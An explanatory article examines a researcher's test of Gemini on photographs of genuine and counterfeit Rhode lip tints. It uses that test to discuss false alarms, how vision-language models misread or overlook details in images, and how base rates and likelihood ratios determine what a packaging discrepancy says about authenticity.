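# Why an AI model that spots small discrepancies can still misjudge whether something is authentic

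## A test with three lip tints, and the argument it illustrates

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on models of this kind. Some people photograph a product, a picture or a message and ask a chatbot whether it is authentic, meaning that its real origin matches the stated one. A product is authentic if the named brand made it, a picture if a camera took it, and a message if the named sender sent it. The chatbot replies with a verdict, an overall answer that the item is authentic or fake, and usually adds the details that support it.

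Cosmetics are an obvious candidate for such a check. In June 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? bought 34 skincare and make-up products from third-party sellers on four online marketplaces and compared each with a genuine one from a trusted retailer. It judged 23 of the 34 likely to be counterfeit: all six from Vinted, five of six from TikTok Shop, eight of eleven from eBay and four of eleven from Amazon. Some were crude, with misspelled packaging or serum of the wrong colour. Many looked right until the researchers put them next to the genuine product, which online shoppers rarely have in front of them.

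William Grover, a bioengineer at the University of California, Riverside, described his test of the chatbot in a blog post on 26 August 2026, Grover Lab's *Identifying fake cosmetics using artificial intelligence* (2026). His lab develops cheap tools for identifying fake medicines, and he had been buying authentic and counterfeit cosmetics for a separate study. He could hardly tell them apart at a glance. Research and a close look would reveal small inconsistencies, but not every shopper has the time or expertise for that, so Grover wondered whether an existing AI model could inspect products for shoppers before they buy.

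He chose Rhode Peptide Lip Tint, a known target for counterfeiters, and took six photographs of each of three packages, showing the four long sides of the box and then the front and back of the tube. He uploaded each set to Google's Gemini and asked, "Is this tube of Rhode Peptide Lip Tint authentic?" After Gemini answered, he asked, "Are there any other red flags you can find?"

The model was Gemini 3.6 Flash with "Thinking" switched on, a setting that makes it work through intermediate steps before it answers. Google had released it five weeks earlier, on 21 July, according to Google Cloud's developer page *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. In its model card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a summary of what the model can do and where it fails, Google DeepMind calls the model a "workhorse". It reports results in programming, office work, computer use and the reading of complex charts, on which the model scored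 85.2% without tools. None of those results concerns telling real goods from fake ones. Google DeepMind also cautions that the model may hallucinate, or state false things as if they were true.

### Package A

Package A was a fake. Grover bought it for about $5 from an eBay seller he calls sketchy. The authentic lip tint costs around $20. Gemini had only the six photographs and the question, not the price or the seller. It correctly answered that the lip tint "appears to be counterfeit", and gave as its reasons typographical errors and differences between the box and the tube. Grover then checked these reasons one at a time.

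Gemini reported that the ingredients list on the box misspells diisostearyl malate as "Diisosteary! Malate", with an exclamation mark in place of the final l. This is correct, and Grover had spotted it too. He suspects that the counterfeiter photographed or scanned a genuine list and ran it through optical character recognition (software that converts images of text into text), which misread a lower-case L as an exclamation mark. A participant in an online discussion of the post explained that a counterfeiter without the original files has to set the text again because a plain scan would come out fuzzy in print.

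Gemini then reported two errors in the regulatory text on the back of the tube: "SOLOTIONS" for "SOLUTIONS", and a missing space in "LIMITED,STANLAW". The space is missing, but "SOLOTIONS" does not appear on the tube. Gemini mistook glare from the room lighting for a misprint because of how such models process images. Grover remarks that a human wouldn't make this mistake, and he counts it as the first of several that come from the photography.

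If his guess about the ingredients list is right, the counterfeiter's software misread a label and the error was printed on the box. Gemini also misread a label, but the typo it reported existed only in its answer. Someone who had that answer but not the tube could not have told which typo was real.

The next observation impressed Grover most, because he had missed it himself. The box names BIORIUS, with addresses in Belgium and the UK, as the "Responsible Person", the company that answers for a cosmetic's safety under European rules. The tube names PWC Services, in Ireland and the UK. To find this, Gemini had to compare text across photographs and notice a conflict between two lines that each look normal. It added, as a general rule, that authentic products carry identical contact details on the box and the container. Grover's own evidence is narrower, because it comes from the current authentic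 packages he has obtained. These mention only BIORIUS on both box and tube, so PWC on a *recent* package suggests a counterfeit. Older authentic stock could still carry another address, and his evidence doesn't establish the rule for any other brand.

The last detail was the batch number stamped into the crimp of the tube, 112505, which Gemini described as a marking often seen on counterfeit Rhode lip products. Grover rated this correct as well. Several of his counterfeit packages carry the same number although he got them from different sources, and he advises shoppers to avoid any package that has it. Gemini gave no source in the sentence he quotes. Grover's rating doesn't show whether the model learned the number from its training data, which according to Google DeepMind runs to March 2026, or produced a plausible remark that happened to be true.

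Gemini also did not report a clue in the batch number. Manufacturers usually form this number with small interchangeable metal digits in the mould. Plastic flows into the gaps between them, so a reputable manufacturer's tube usually has small ridges between the digits. The fake tube had none, and Grover concludes that the counterfeiter used a single piece of metal with a fixed number. Recognising the missing ridges as evidence takes some knowledge of how factories mould plastic, and proofreading the label would not reveal the clue.

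Gemini made five specific observations about package A, four of which were true, and reached the right verdict. A shopper who had tested only this package would have had some reason to be impressed.

### The same verdict three times

According to a participant in the online discussion, Gemini called all three packages fake, but not all of them were. Another participant also assumed that the method had flagged genuine products as fake.

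To say exactly what went wrong takes a few terms. A false alarm is a verdict of "fake" on an authentic item. A miss is a verdict of "authentic" on a fake one. Since package A was fake and at least one of the others was authentic, the three packages fall out like this:

| | Gemini calls it fake | Gemini calls it authentic |
|---|---|---|
| The item is fake | 1 or 2 packages, including A | 0 (a miss) |
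| The item is authentic | 1 or 2 packages (a false alarm) | 0 |

Each row yields a rate. The detection rate is the share of fakes that the model calls fake, and the specificity is the share of authentic items that it calls authentic. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* defines the same two rates for diagnostic tests in medicine, where the detection rate is called sensitivity. On Grover's packages, Gemini's detection rate was 100% and its specificity was 0%. Both figures hold whether the set contained one authentic package or two.

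The share of correct verdicts, by contrast, depends on how many packages were authentic. It is two out of three if one was authentic and one out of three if two were, although the model did the same thing in both cases. Similarly, a tool that answered "fake" to every photograph without looking at it would have been right on 23 of the 34 products that Which? bought, taking the researchers' judgements as correct. It would have scored perfectly on the products from Vinted and poorly on those from Amazon. These scores differ only because of the base rate, the share of fakes among such items before anyone examines one.

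Such a tool cannot score well on Youden's index, which is the detection rate plus the specificity minus one. W. J. Youden proposed the index in 1950, though the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had published it in another context in 1884. A perfect test scores 1, while a test that gives "fake" equally often for fakes and for authentic items scores 0, and its verdict doesn't help tell them apart. For the lip tints, the index is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

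### A stopped clock, or a second pair of eyes

Grover, who describes himself as pretty negative about AI, wrote that the experience made him "cautiously optimistic" about its role in protecting consumers. The participant who had reported the three identical verdicts found this baffling. They argued that a tool that calls everything fake doesn't help tell items apart, and asked whether Grover also thought well of stopped clocks because they are right twice a day.

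The commenter is right about the verdicts, and Youden's index puts the same complaint in numbers. The comparison with a stopped clock fits less well, because a stopped clock gives only a time, while Gemini's answer on package A also included details that anyone holding the box could check. One of those details was new to a man who studies counterfeits professionally. Grover had reason to be impressed by the observations.

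Still, Grover had set out to learn whether consumers could verify an item by photographing it before they paid. Consumers who need this help can't judge how much a mismatched company name matters, whereas an expert can discard the bad observations, keep the good ones and ignore the verdict. On this evidence, the critic has the stronger argument about the use Grover had in mind, though Gemini did rather well as an assistant to an expert like him.

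One participant in the same discussion suspected that, even without false alarms, the method would not last, because counterfeiters who noticed that AI was costing them sales would run their own packaging through AI and fix the errors first. Grover agreed about typos, but he hopes later models, perhaps ones trained for the purpose, will detect subtler things, such as the pattern that injection moulding leaves in plastic or the surface finish of a pill. Counterfeiters would find those harder to fix than a spelling mistake. Another participant doubted that counterfeiters would even bother to fix the spelling, since they sell well enough without spending another $100 on a designer. And one reported good results using AI to spot fakes and reproductions at live auctions, where there is little time to look, but gave no figures.

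### How much weight three packages can bear

One case is enough to prove that something can happen. Package A shows that a general-purpose model can find real discrepancies in ordinary photographs, including a conflict between two objects that a specialist missed. If the account of the other packages is right, the test also shows that the same model can call an authentic item fake.

The test is too small to show how often Gemini catches counterfeits or raises false alarms. If Gemini correctly clears 90% of authentic lip tints, it has a 10% chance of flagging any given one, so a false alarm would be only mildly surprising if Grover's set held a single authentic package. If the set held two, and the errors were independent, the chance of two false alarms would be 1%, which is much harder to dismiss. By the usual 95% standard, one false alarm on one authentic item is compatible with any specificity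 (the share of authentic items correctly cleared) up to 95%, and two out of two with any specificity up to about 78%. Lowering that upper limit to 10% would take about thirty authentic packages, with a false alarm on every one. The evidence on detection is similarly weak, since a coin toss would have had a 50% chance of catching package A.

The errors were also probably not independent. Grover photographed three packages of the same product and tested them on the same model. If his lighting put glare on one tube, it may well have put glare on another, so the three packages would count as fewer than three separate trials. He also describes only one run per package. Google Cloud lists a default of 1.0 for the model's "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At that setting, the same photographs can produce a different answer on a second try.

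The follow-up question was also slanted, because asking for "other red flags" assumes that there are more. Grover didn't ask Gemini in either question to list signs that a package was authentic. The slant cannot explain the first verdict on package A, which answered a neutral question, but it may well have lengthened the list of suspicions.

Finally, the labels "authentic" and "fake" rest on what Grover calls his "professional assessment". For package A, the price, the seller and the recurring batch number all support the same conclusion, but such judgements can be wrong. Which? researchers compared 23 products with genuine ones and contacted the manufacturers for comment, yet Which? still called the products only "likely" to be counterfeit. In a set of three, one wrong label could turn a false alarm into a correct detection, leaving no authentic package from which to measure specificity,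 instead of a specificity of 0%.

### The argument in separate claims

The lip tint test illustrates a wider argument about AI models as judges of authenticity. The argument has several parts, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

1. Vision-language models find real discrepancies in photographs. A discrepancy is a detail that differs from what the observer expects of a genuine item, such as a typo or a company name on the tube that doesn't match the box.
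2. Judging authenticity is a different task from finding discrepancies. It depends on how much more often each discrepancy occurs with fakes than with authentic items, a quantity that statisticians call the likelihood ratio, and on how the separate observations add up.
3. A model can be good at finding discrepancies and bad at judging authenticity.
4. Confident wording hides the bad judgement, because the user sees the true details and extends the same trust to the verdict.

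Package A supports the claim about finding discrepancies, although one of the five observations was an effect of the lighting. The claim that judging authenticity is a separate task needs more defence. A reasonable objection is that a model with perfect eyesight and perfect knowledge of the genuine lip tint would find discrepancies on every fake and none on any authentic tube, so judging would require only careful looking.

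That would be true if all authentic tubes were alike and no fake were a perfect copy. But brands redesign boxes, change the companies that represent them and print different labels for different countries, and printers make mistakes. A discrepancy is a difference from what the examiner expects, so outdated or overly strict expectations will produce discrepancies on an authentic item. Grover himself wrote that a reputable product shouldn't have typos like the missing space, then immediately added that he would revisit the statement. Some fakes also have no flaw that a camera can record. Which? bought a fake setting spray on Amazon, for more than the recommended price, that looked genuine from the outside but had a cloying floral scent that the real one lacked. A model given six sharp photographs of that bottle could easily have failed to identify it as fake.

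The lip tint test only suggests that a model can be good at spotting discrepancies and bad at judging authenticity. A false alarm can happen because the model reports something that isn't there, as it did with "SOLOTIONS", and reasons soundly from that mistake. It can also happen because the model reads the package correctly but treats a harmless detail as proof of a fake. Only the second kind of error supports the claim, and three identical verdicts don't show which kind occurred. The difference matters in practice because softer lighting would fix a misreading but wouldn't help a model that treats any typo as proof of a fake.

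The answer on package A was confidently worded only in part. Its opening sentence hedged slightly with "appears", but a later claim about a nonexistent misspelling had no hedge and shared a sentence with a real missing space. The rule about matching contact details was also stated as fact. Grover caught the false claim about the misspelling by looking closely at his own photograph, which a shopper could also do. The rule is harder to check, because Grover used authentic packages he had bought for his research, and a shopper still deciding whether to buy a first tube has nothing to compare.

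## How a model reads details from a photograph, and where it misreads them

Gemini used the same process when it wrongly reported "SOLOTIONS" and when it read two company names correctly. A vision-language model usually converts a photograph into numbers only once and writes its answer from those numbers, whereas a person who doubts their reading of a label can look again and tilt it to the light.

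### From photograph to sentence

Software first resizes the photograph to fit a limit on the number of pixels, then cuts it into small square patches. A neural network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes how the patch looks in its surroundings. A smaller network, the projector, converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the same form the language model uses for words. *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes this sequence as the standard recipe.

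The language model receives the visual tokens and the question, then writes its answer piece by piece. At each step it estimates how probable every possible next piece of text is, given these inputs and what it has already written. A reported detail, such as a misspelt ingredient, is therefore a probable continuation of the text. The basic design has no separate step that checks the finished sentence against the photograph.

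The size limits vary a lot. According to *Media resolution*, in Google's developer documentation, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models turn an image into about 1,120 tokens by default, with settings from 280 to 2,240. If a 12-megapixel phone photograph were spread evenly over 1,120 tokens, each would describe a square about 100 pixels wide, which could hold several words of an ingredients list. In OpenAI's worked example, an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels is divided into 1,024 patches, each 32 pixels wide. The phone photograph would need fewer than 12,000 patches of that size, and OpenAI accepts up to 30,000 per image, though some models and settings have lower limits.

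Shrinking a photograph does the most harm to small print. Letters one millimetre high, on a 12-centimetre box that fills a frame 4,000 pixels long, are about 33 pixels tall. If the photograph is shrunk to a quarter of its width and height, they are about 8 pixels tall. To measure how text size affects reading, Tang and Shin paid 244 people to walk backwards while filming objects with text on them, about a third of which were food and drink packaging. They took the correct text from the sharp opening frames and tested models on the later ones. The models' reading began to degrade when text was about 20 pixels tall. On clean, computer-generated charts, the same models could read letters of about 5 pixels, so blur, angle and video compression matter as well as size.

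When a word in an image is unclear, a model tends to read it as the spelling that was more common in its training data. Suppose a blurred letter looks twice as much like an O as a U, but the training data contained SOLUTIONS a thousand times for every SOLOTIONS. Combining the two ratios makes the correct spelling 500 times as probable. Models don't do this calculation explicitly, but training pushes them towards similar results, which usually helps. *When Low CER is Not Enough*, a 2026 analysis of historical Uruguayan documents, points out that good benchmark scores may partly reflect this ability to exploit regularities in language. It is a drawback when someone is checking a package for typos, because the model can read a misspelled word as the correct one.

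By that reasoning, glare should have led Gemini to read the ordinary spelling. But the likely reading also depends on the conversation, and when an answer is already listing printing errors, another is a likely continuation. That may be why "SOLOTIONS" appeared in the answer, although Grover's test can't confirm this.

### Misreading what is there

Models identify products less accurately when the photograph is poor. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 1,859 photographs of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. The models had to identify the product, brand and variety. On the 729 photographs without faults, GPT-4.1 was right 98.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 95.7%. On the 1,130 with blur, bad framing, rotation or another fault, their accuracy fell to 74.9% and 71.7%. Blur had the largest effect, reducing the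 odds of a correct answer by 88%.

A curved surface alone caused few errors. In good photographs, GPT-4.1 identified 98.8% of the products with rounded labels. But only nine good photographs showed a block of text on a curved surface, such as the back of a lip tint tube, and Gemini got two of those wrong. There were too few overexposed photographs to measure the effect of glare.

Identifying a product is also much easier than proofreading its label. A brand name can stay legible when blur makes the ingredients list unreadable, so these results probably understate how often a model would misread small print in the same photographs. However, both models date from 2025, and a sighted shopper can usually take a sharper picture.

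A misprint can also make a model misread the words around it. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 pages of English, Chinese and Korean text and had 15 systems transcribe crisp images of the pages. On English pages with scrambled words, GPT-5.4-mini got 2.45% of the unaltered words wrong, up from 0.73% on clean pages. Gemini 3 Flash's error rate rose only from 0.35% to 0.41%. When a counterfeit label has real typos, some models may therefore report a few that aren't there, though few labels are as garbled as these pages.

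### Reporting what is absent

Some discrepancies are missing features, such as a safety seal, a hologram or the ridges between the digits of Grover's batch number. To find one, a model has to report that the feature is absent, but expecting the feature makes the model more likely to report that it is present.

In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice when part of an object is missing. They used 452 pairs of images, each with a real photograph of an ordinary object and a copy with one part removed that the object can't work without, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. They made 64% of the copies with an AI image editor and the rest with a manual eraser. In October 2026 they asked nine models released that year whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. Three people answered the same question without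 knowing which images had been edited.

| | Removed part reported as not visible | Original answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.1% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 60.4% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.2% | 98.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.9% | 99.8% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 46.2% | 97.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45.1% | 96.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42.7% | 99.1% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 39.6% | 96.2% |
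| Three people | 97.6% | 100.0% |

The models recognized the parts in the original pictures, so their errors can't be explained by unfamiliarity with the parts or by the parts being too small to make out. When the part was missing, five of the nine models still reported it as visible in more than half of the pictures, and they called it "clearly visible" more often than "hard to see". All nine models got the same 73 items wrong.

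Naming the part in the question might have influenced the models' answers, so Luo and colleagues also asked five of the models to list the parts they could see. The ranking stayed the same, and the detection rates were within 8 points of the earlier ones after a correction for parts that models leave out anyway. The human score is slightly inflated because the same three people's answers decided which pictures went back for re-editing, but that can't explain a gap of 27 points or more.

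The models also changed their answers when asked the same question twice. They switched between "not visible" and one of the "visible" answers on 5.5% to 22.6% of the edited pictures, depending on the model, although no model's overall rate moved by more than 4 points. A shopper who asks only once might therefore get an answer that would change if they asked again.

### Overlooking what is present

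A model can also miss something odd in plain view. *LADBench* (Kondapalli, Radovanovic and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on just over 1,000 scenes made by an image generator, each with one thing that most people would find obviously wrong, like a mailbox in the middle of a road or a toddler feeding an alligator at a zoo. A model first received the picture with no text, and earned full marks if its reply identified the fault. If it missed the fault, it got the picture again with the message "There is something wrong with this image. Can you detect it?" and could earn two thirds of the marks. If it failed again, it got a hint about the category and could earn one third.

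Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best weighted score, 70.11%. It found 46% of the faults unaided and another 41% with help, and missed the other 13%. The five closed models (those whose developers don't publish the weights) mentioned the fault unprompted in 29% to 54% of pictures, and Gemini 3 Flash did so most often.

Missing a fault at the first step is only weak evidence that a model can't see it, because nobody had asked for faults and the model may just have been describing the scene. Failures after the explicit warning are stronger evidence. The grading is somewhat uncertain, since GPT-5-nano marked the replies and people found errors in about a tenth of its marks. Adjusting for those errors would put Gemini 3 Flash first, at 76.63%. A mailbox in the road is large, so these failures have little to do with resolution.

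Telling a model that something is wrong can help it find real faults, but can also lead it to report faults that aren't there. Kondapalli and colleagues also tried the prompts on 100 ordinary phone photographs. Without any text, the models rarely reported a fault. When the message said there was one, they correctly found nothing in only 2% to 46% of the photographs, depending on the model (20% for Gemini 3 Flash). Grover's request for "other red flags" also assumes that something is wrong, though less bluntly.

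Models often overlook errors in printed text by silently correcting them. For example, a model may transcribe "prbolem" on a label as "problem". Lee and colleagues found such corrections in nearly all the vision-language models they tested, but not in Gemini 3 Flash. Silent corrections made up 24% of GPT-5.4-mini's errors on scrambled words, but the model got only 3.4% of those words wrong, so it silently corrected fewer than one in a hundred. When a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, read single highlighted words, it corrected up to 10% of the short scrambled ones and none with eight or more letters. An instruction to transcribe everything exactly and correct nothing reduced the extra errors from altered text by roughly 30% to 50% in the two small models they tried it on.

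A model can copy a misspelling faithfully without recognising it as one. *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* (Liang and Zhang, 2025) reports that models including GPT-4o and Claude did much worse than humans on real misspellings in photographs, particularly at supplying the right spelling.

### What zooming and cropping repair

Enlarging the relevant part of a photograph helps a model read details that are lost when the whole image is shrunk. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters). One of their tests, V\*, has 191 questions about details in photographs. The models answered 48% to 59% correctly from copies with 17 times fewer pixels than the originals, and 91% to 95% when Ge and colleagues added a crop of the right region from the original.

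Much of that gain came without new pixels. Across the tests, enlarging the coarse region that the model had already received fixed 47% to 73% of the failures that the full zoom fixed, because the same pixels then filled more tokens. Reading print depended more on the lost detail. Enlarging fixed only about half of the text failures at the strongest shrinkage, and going beyond about four times the size made the results worse. For a shopper, a separate close-up of the ingredients list is therefore likely to work better than one picture of the whole box. Cropping an existing photograph may also help.

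These crops, however, came from known locations. When the models had to find the right spot themselves in a heavily shrunk picture, their boxes covered it for only 19% to 62% of the questions. Finding the right spot is even harder when inspecting a package, because nobody can tell the model in advance where the flaw is, or whether there is one.

Tang and Shin report that repeated zooming substantially improves the reading of degraded text but takes one to seven minutes per image. *Zooming without Zooming* (2026) offers a way to avoid this delay by training a model on close-ups so that it later needs to process the full picture only once.

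There are signs that a model can take in a detail and then lose it before answering, a failure that zooming in cannot fix. Lee and colleagues found that scrambled words drew more of Qwen3-VL-4B's attention than the correctly spelt originals at several stages of processing, yet the model sometimes wrote the ordinary spelling. Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal state of Qwen3-VL-8B, and it told edited pictures from originals better than the model's own answers did. This second result is only suggestive because, as they caution, the classifier may have picked up traces of the editing rather than the missing part.

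Help from another tool also had limited effect. Luo and colleagues gave each model a simulated report from an object detector, stating that the part was not there. Even when the model received the report after its first answer and was asked to reconsider, 44% to 85% of the initial errors remained.

### How far the newest models have closed the gap

Reading clean print is close to solved. Gemini 3 Flash had a word error rate of 0.34% on the unaltered English pages in Lee and colleagues' test. Blurred and distant print is harder. On Tang and Shin's household scenes, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.72 out of 1 in a single look, about the same as a far smaller model that they had trained for the task. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) compared 18 models on 812 samples with visual damage and found that higher accuracy on undamaged images didn't necessarily bring more robustness, so a buyer can't rely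 on a system's results with clean images to predict how it will handle damaged ones.

The gap is widest for missing parts, where the best of the nine models scored 70% and people scored 98%. None of these tests included Grover's Gemini 3.6 Flash or any Gemini 4 model. But Gemini 3 Flash was the most faithful vision-language model on altered English text and the best at pointing out faults without being asked, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was the best at noticing missing parts. Grover had therefore probably picked one of the better models for reading details from photographs.

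Reading photographs more accurately would prevent many of the wrong verdicts that begin with a false observation. These include false alarms, but also fakes that pass because the model overlooks a typo by reading the word as if it were spelled correctly, or reports a missing seal as present because it expects one. Better reading would not help when the model reads a harmless detail correctly and takes it as proof of a fake. It could even cause more false alarms, because the model would notice more of the smudges and misprints that authentic packages also have, unless it also knew how strongly such flaws suggest a fake.

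## How much a single discrepancy says about authenticity

Suppose a chatbot correctly reports a typo on a product's box. How strongly the typo suggests a fake depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the rate of such typos among fakes divided by the rate among authentic items. If 80% of fakes and 20% of authentic items had such a typo, the ratio would be 4. At a ratio of 1, the typo would be no evidence either way, and below 1 it would be evidence that the item is authentic.

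### From a ratio to a probability

A ratio of 4 doesn't mean that the item is four times as likely to be fake as authentic. That also depends on the base rate, or how common fakes are to begin with. Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest in odds, meaning the number of fakes for every authentic item:

odds after seeing the detail = odds before × likelihood ratio

The rule is just a way of counting. The table below applies it to 1,000 items from a source where 67% are fake and 1,000 from a source where 2% are fake. The typo rates are illustrative.

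| | Base rate 67% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes | 670 | 20 |
| Authentic items | 330 | 980 |
| Fakes with a typo (80%) | 536 | 16 |
| Authentic items with a typo (20%) | 66 | 196 |
| Chance that an item with a typo is fake | 536 of 602, or 89% | 16 of 212, or 7.5% |

A base rate of 67% is odds of about 2 to 1 that the box is fake, and the typo quadruples them to 8 to 1. A base rate of 2% is odds of 1 to 49, which the same typo raises to only 4 to 49. The probability that the box is fake is then about 89% in the first case and 8% in the second.

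A label without a typo is evidence that an item is authentic. With these rates, 20% of fakes and 80% of authentic items have no typo, so the likelihood ratio for being fake is one quarter. If 67% of items are fake, one without a typo still has a 34% chance of being fake.

### Which base rate applies

The 67% comes from test purchases by Which?, where 23 of 34 products were likely counterfeits. A product with the illustrative typo would have a 91% chance of being fake if it came from eBay, where 8 of 11 purchases were likely fakes, and a 70% chance if it came from Amazon, where 4 of 11 were.

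These figures are not rates for all listings, because Which? bought only products of eight well-known brands and only from third-party sellers, not from the brands or marketplaces themselves. The samples are also so small that, by the usual 95% standard, 4 out of 11 is compatible with any rate from 11% to 69%, and 8 out of 11 with any from 39% to 94%.

Even those ranges assume the purchases were independent, and some probably weren't. According to Which?'s *At least two thirds of cosmetics we bought from online marketplaces*, three bottles of Charlotte Tilbury setting spray from eBay, TikTok Shop and Vinted had the same wrong smell and very similar wrong lettering, which suggests a single source. The researchers also had unresolved doubts about five other products. If all five were fake, the overall share of fakes would be 82%.

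Other test purchases have gone even worse. Wirecutter's *I Hired a Lab to Counterfeit-Test a Dozen Suspicious Beauty Products* (2026) describes how a journalist bought 12 products from third-party sellers on Amazon, eBay, Shein and Walmart. A cosmetic chemist judged all 12 counterfeit, though a second expert was less strict and the journalist admits to having half wanted to be scammed. By contrast, OECD's *The real cost of counterfeits is higher than you think* (2025) estimates that counterfeits made up 2.3% of world trade in 2021, close to the 2% in the example. That estimate measures the value of counterfeits across all kinds of goods, so it isn't a rate for lip tints either. The right figure for a tube from the brand's own website is presumably far below 2%.

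A photograph of a box doesn't show which of these situations applies. The seller and the price are better guides, and Grover gave Gemini neither. In the Which? test, a La Roche-Posay serum from eBay came in packaging that appeared genuine, but the researchers were suspicious because it cost £14.49 instead of £40 and the seller had already sold 551. A very low price is stronger evidence that a product is fake than an ordinary price is that it's real, though. Wirecutter's suspect Rhode lip treatment cost $18, only two dollars less than usual.

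People who ask a chatbot about a tube probably already have some doubt about it. The base rate of fakes is therefore likely to be higher among items people ask about than among everything they buy, but a model can't infer from this how much higher.

### The rate among authentic items

Users and models also seldom know how often authentic items have the same discrepancy. In the next table, the share of fakes with a typo stays at 80%, and only the share of authentic items with a typo changes.

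| Authentic items with a typo | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a fake at a 2% base rate | Chance of a fake at a 67% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 7.5% | 89% |
| 5% | 16 | 25% | 97% |
| 1% | 80 | 62% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 94% | over 99.9% |

When most items are fake, misjudging how often authentic items contain a discrepancy hardly matters, because "fake" is the more likely answer anyway. When fakes are rare, the verdict depends on that estimate. The rate also limits how strongly a discrepancy can suggest a fake. If 20% of authentic items have a typo, typos are only five times as common among fakes even if every fake has one.

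A shopper who has owned one or two tubes can't tell whether 0.1% or 5% of authentic ones have typos. Grover could only check the authentic packages he had obtained. A model has read far more than either of them, but much of what people write about typos on cosmetics is advice on spotting fakes, and few people post a picture of an authentic box to report a smudge. A model may well have learned that fakes often have typos without learning how often authentic items do. It would then be likely to treat "most fakes have typos" as if it meant "most items with typos are fake".

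### Typos on authentic goods

Brands recommend looking for errors. Google, for example, lists packaging or documentation with "multiple" printing, spelling or grammatical errors as a sign of counterfeit Google hardware. This is more cautious than a rule that authentic goods have no errors, since it allows for an isolated mistake.

Some evidence supports the advice, at least for medicines. *Screening for substandard and falsified medicines in Nigeria using visual inspection* covered more than 200 samples. All four falsified medicines were recognisable by eye, and serious misspellings of the active ingredient were among the main clues. *Surveillance for falsified and substandard medicines in Africa and Asia* describes a fake pack of the fertility drug Clomid with "clomifère" printed instead of "clomifène", and a fake antibiotic attributed to a German manufacturer that doesn't exist. A nonexistent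 manufacturer is about as strong a clue as possible, because an authentic pack would almost never name one.

Typos on authentic packaging seem to be uncommon. Ragan's *7 misspellings and typos on packaging* calls them "astonishingly rare", although this is an impression, not a count. The 20% in the worked example is therefore probably much too high for a misspelt word on a lip tint, so the ratio for a real typo is probably higher than 4.

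Still, authentic goods can have errors, and sometimes large numbers of them do. In November 2024, buyers of Mattel's dolls for the film *Wicked* found that the web address on the back of the box led to an adult site. Mattel confirmed the misprint and apologised (Lake, 2024, *Mattel was supposed to have a hit with its ‘Wicked’ dolls*). A chatbot that compared the address with the film's real one would have correctly found an alarming discrepancy, even though the doll was authentic.

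Australia's central bank printed "responsibilty" in the tiny text on its new 50-dollar note, and about 46 million of the notes were in use when the error became public, according to the BBC's *Australia's A$50 note misspells responsibility*. The notes remain legal tender, and those printed since 2019 have the correct spelling, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *New Banknote Series*. Authentic earlier notes have the typo, so correct spelling, rather than the typo, is grounds for suspicion in a note that purports to be from 2018.

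An average rate of typos can also mislead, because a wrong letter in a printer's file goes onto every copy until someone corrects it. A product might have no typos for years and then have the same one on every box for a few months. A shopper who buys during those months will find the same flaw on other people's boxes, which may seem to confirm that the boxes are counterfeit.

Authentic boxes can also contradict their contents, much as the two company names did on Grover's package A. Epocrates' *Endo issues expanded recall for clonazepam over strength mislabeling* (2024) reports that some cartons of a seizure medicine showed the wrong strength, while the blister strips inside showed the right one. RecallCheck's *Browse Drug Recalls* lists cartons labelled as capsaicin cream that might contain tubes of sodium fluoride. OEM Magazine's *GSK Label Mistakes Athlete’s Foot with Jock Itch* reports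 that GlaxoSmithKline recalled 462,732 bottles of foot powder because some had the wrong product code and others were labelled as a jock itch treatment.

Recalls show that authentic tubes are sometimes sold in the wrong box, but not how often, because nobody reports the millions of correct cartons. Recalls also take many of the faulty products off sale. A mismatch between box and tube can therefore still be good evidence of a fake, though not proof.

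### Differences that are not errors

Many differences between authentic packages are deliberate. The cosmetics brand Sol de Janeiro wrote in *How do I know which packaging I will receive?* that it planned to sell its old and new packaging side by side until the old stock ran out. Go-To, a skincare brand, warns in *Why We're Changing Our Packaging* that a single order may contain both old and new packaging. The Ordinary switched from a white dropper to a black one on a caffeine serum when supplies ran short during the pandemic, and told customers that the black dropper did not mean the product was inauthentic. A model that had learned the serum's appearance from older pictures could easily have concluded that it did.

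Even specialists can find such differences hard to interpret. Wirecutter bought two bottles of a Drunk Elephant serum and compared their boxes with the brand's own. The lot codes, which identify a production batch, were in a slightly different place and seemed to have been applied with a different technology. A chemist took this as a sign of a fake, but the serum was a 97% chemical match for the real one, and a second expert thought it was probably genuine. Drunk Elephant might have settled the disagreement by saying whether it had changed its printing, but the company didn't reply before publication.

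Goods made for another country are even harder to judge. Wirecutter also bought a SkinCeuticals vitamin C serum that had a European mark on its label and was orange, while the American version was pale yellow. L'Oréal, which owns the brand, tested the bottle and said it was authentic and that the European formula is darker even when fresh. Both of Wirecutter's experts were sceptical, because vitamin C serum also darkens as it spoils and a company has little reason to admit that its product has gone off.

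An online seller who discussed Wirecutter's article objected that genuine imports often have packaging unlike the American version, so many of the differences might be innocent. Another participant replied that counterfeiters could use this excuse for any flaw. The excuse is more plausible for some details than for others. Imports make a second language or a European mark more common on authentic goods, so those details are weaker evidence of a fake, but imports don't explain a misspelt ingredient.

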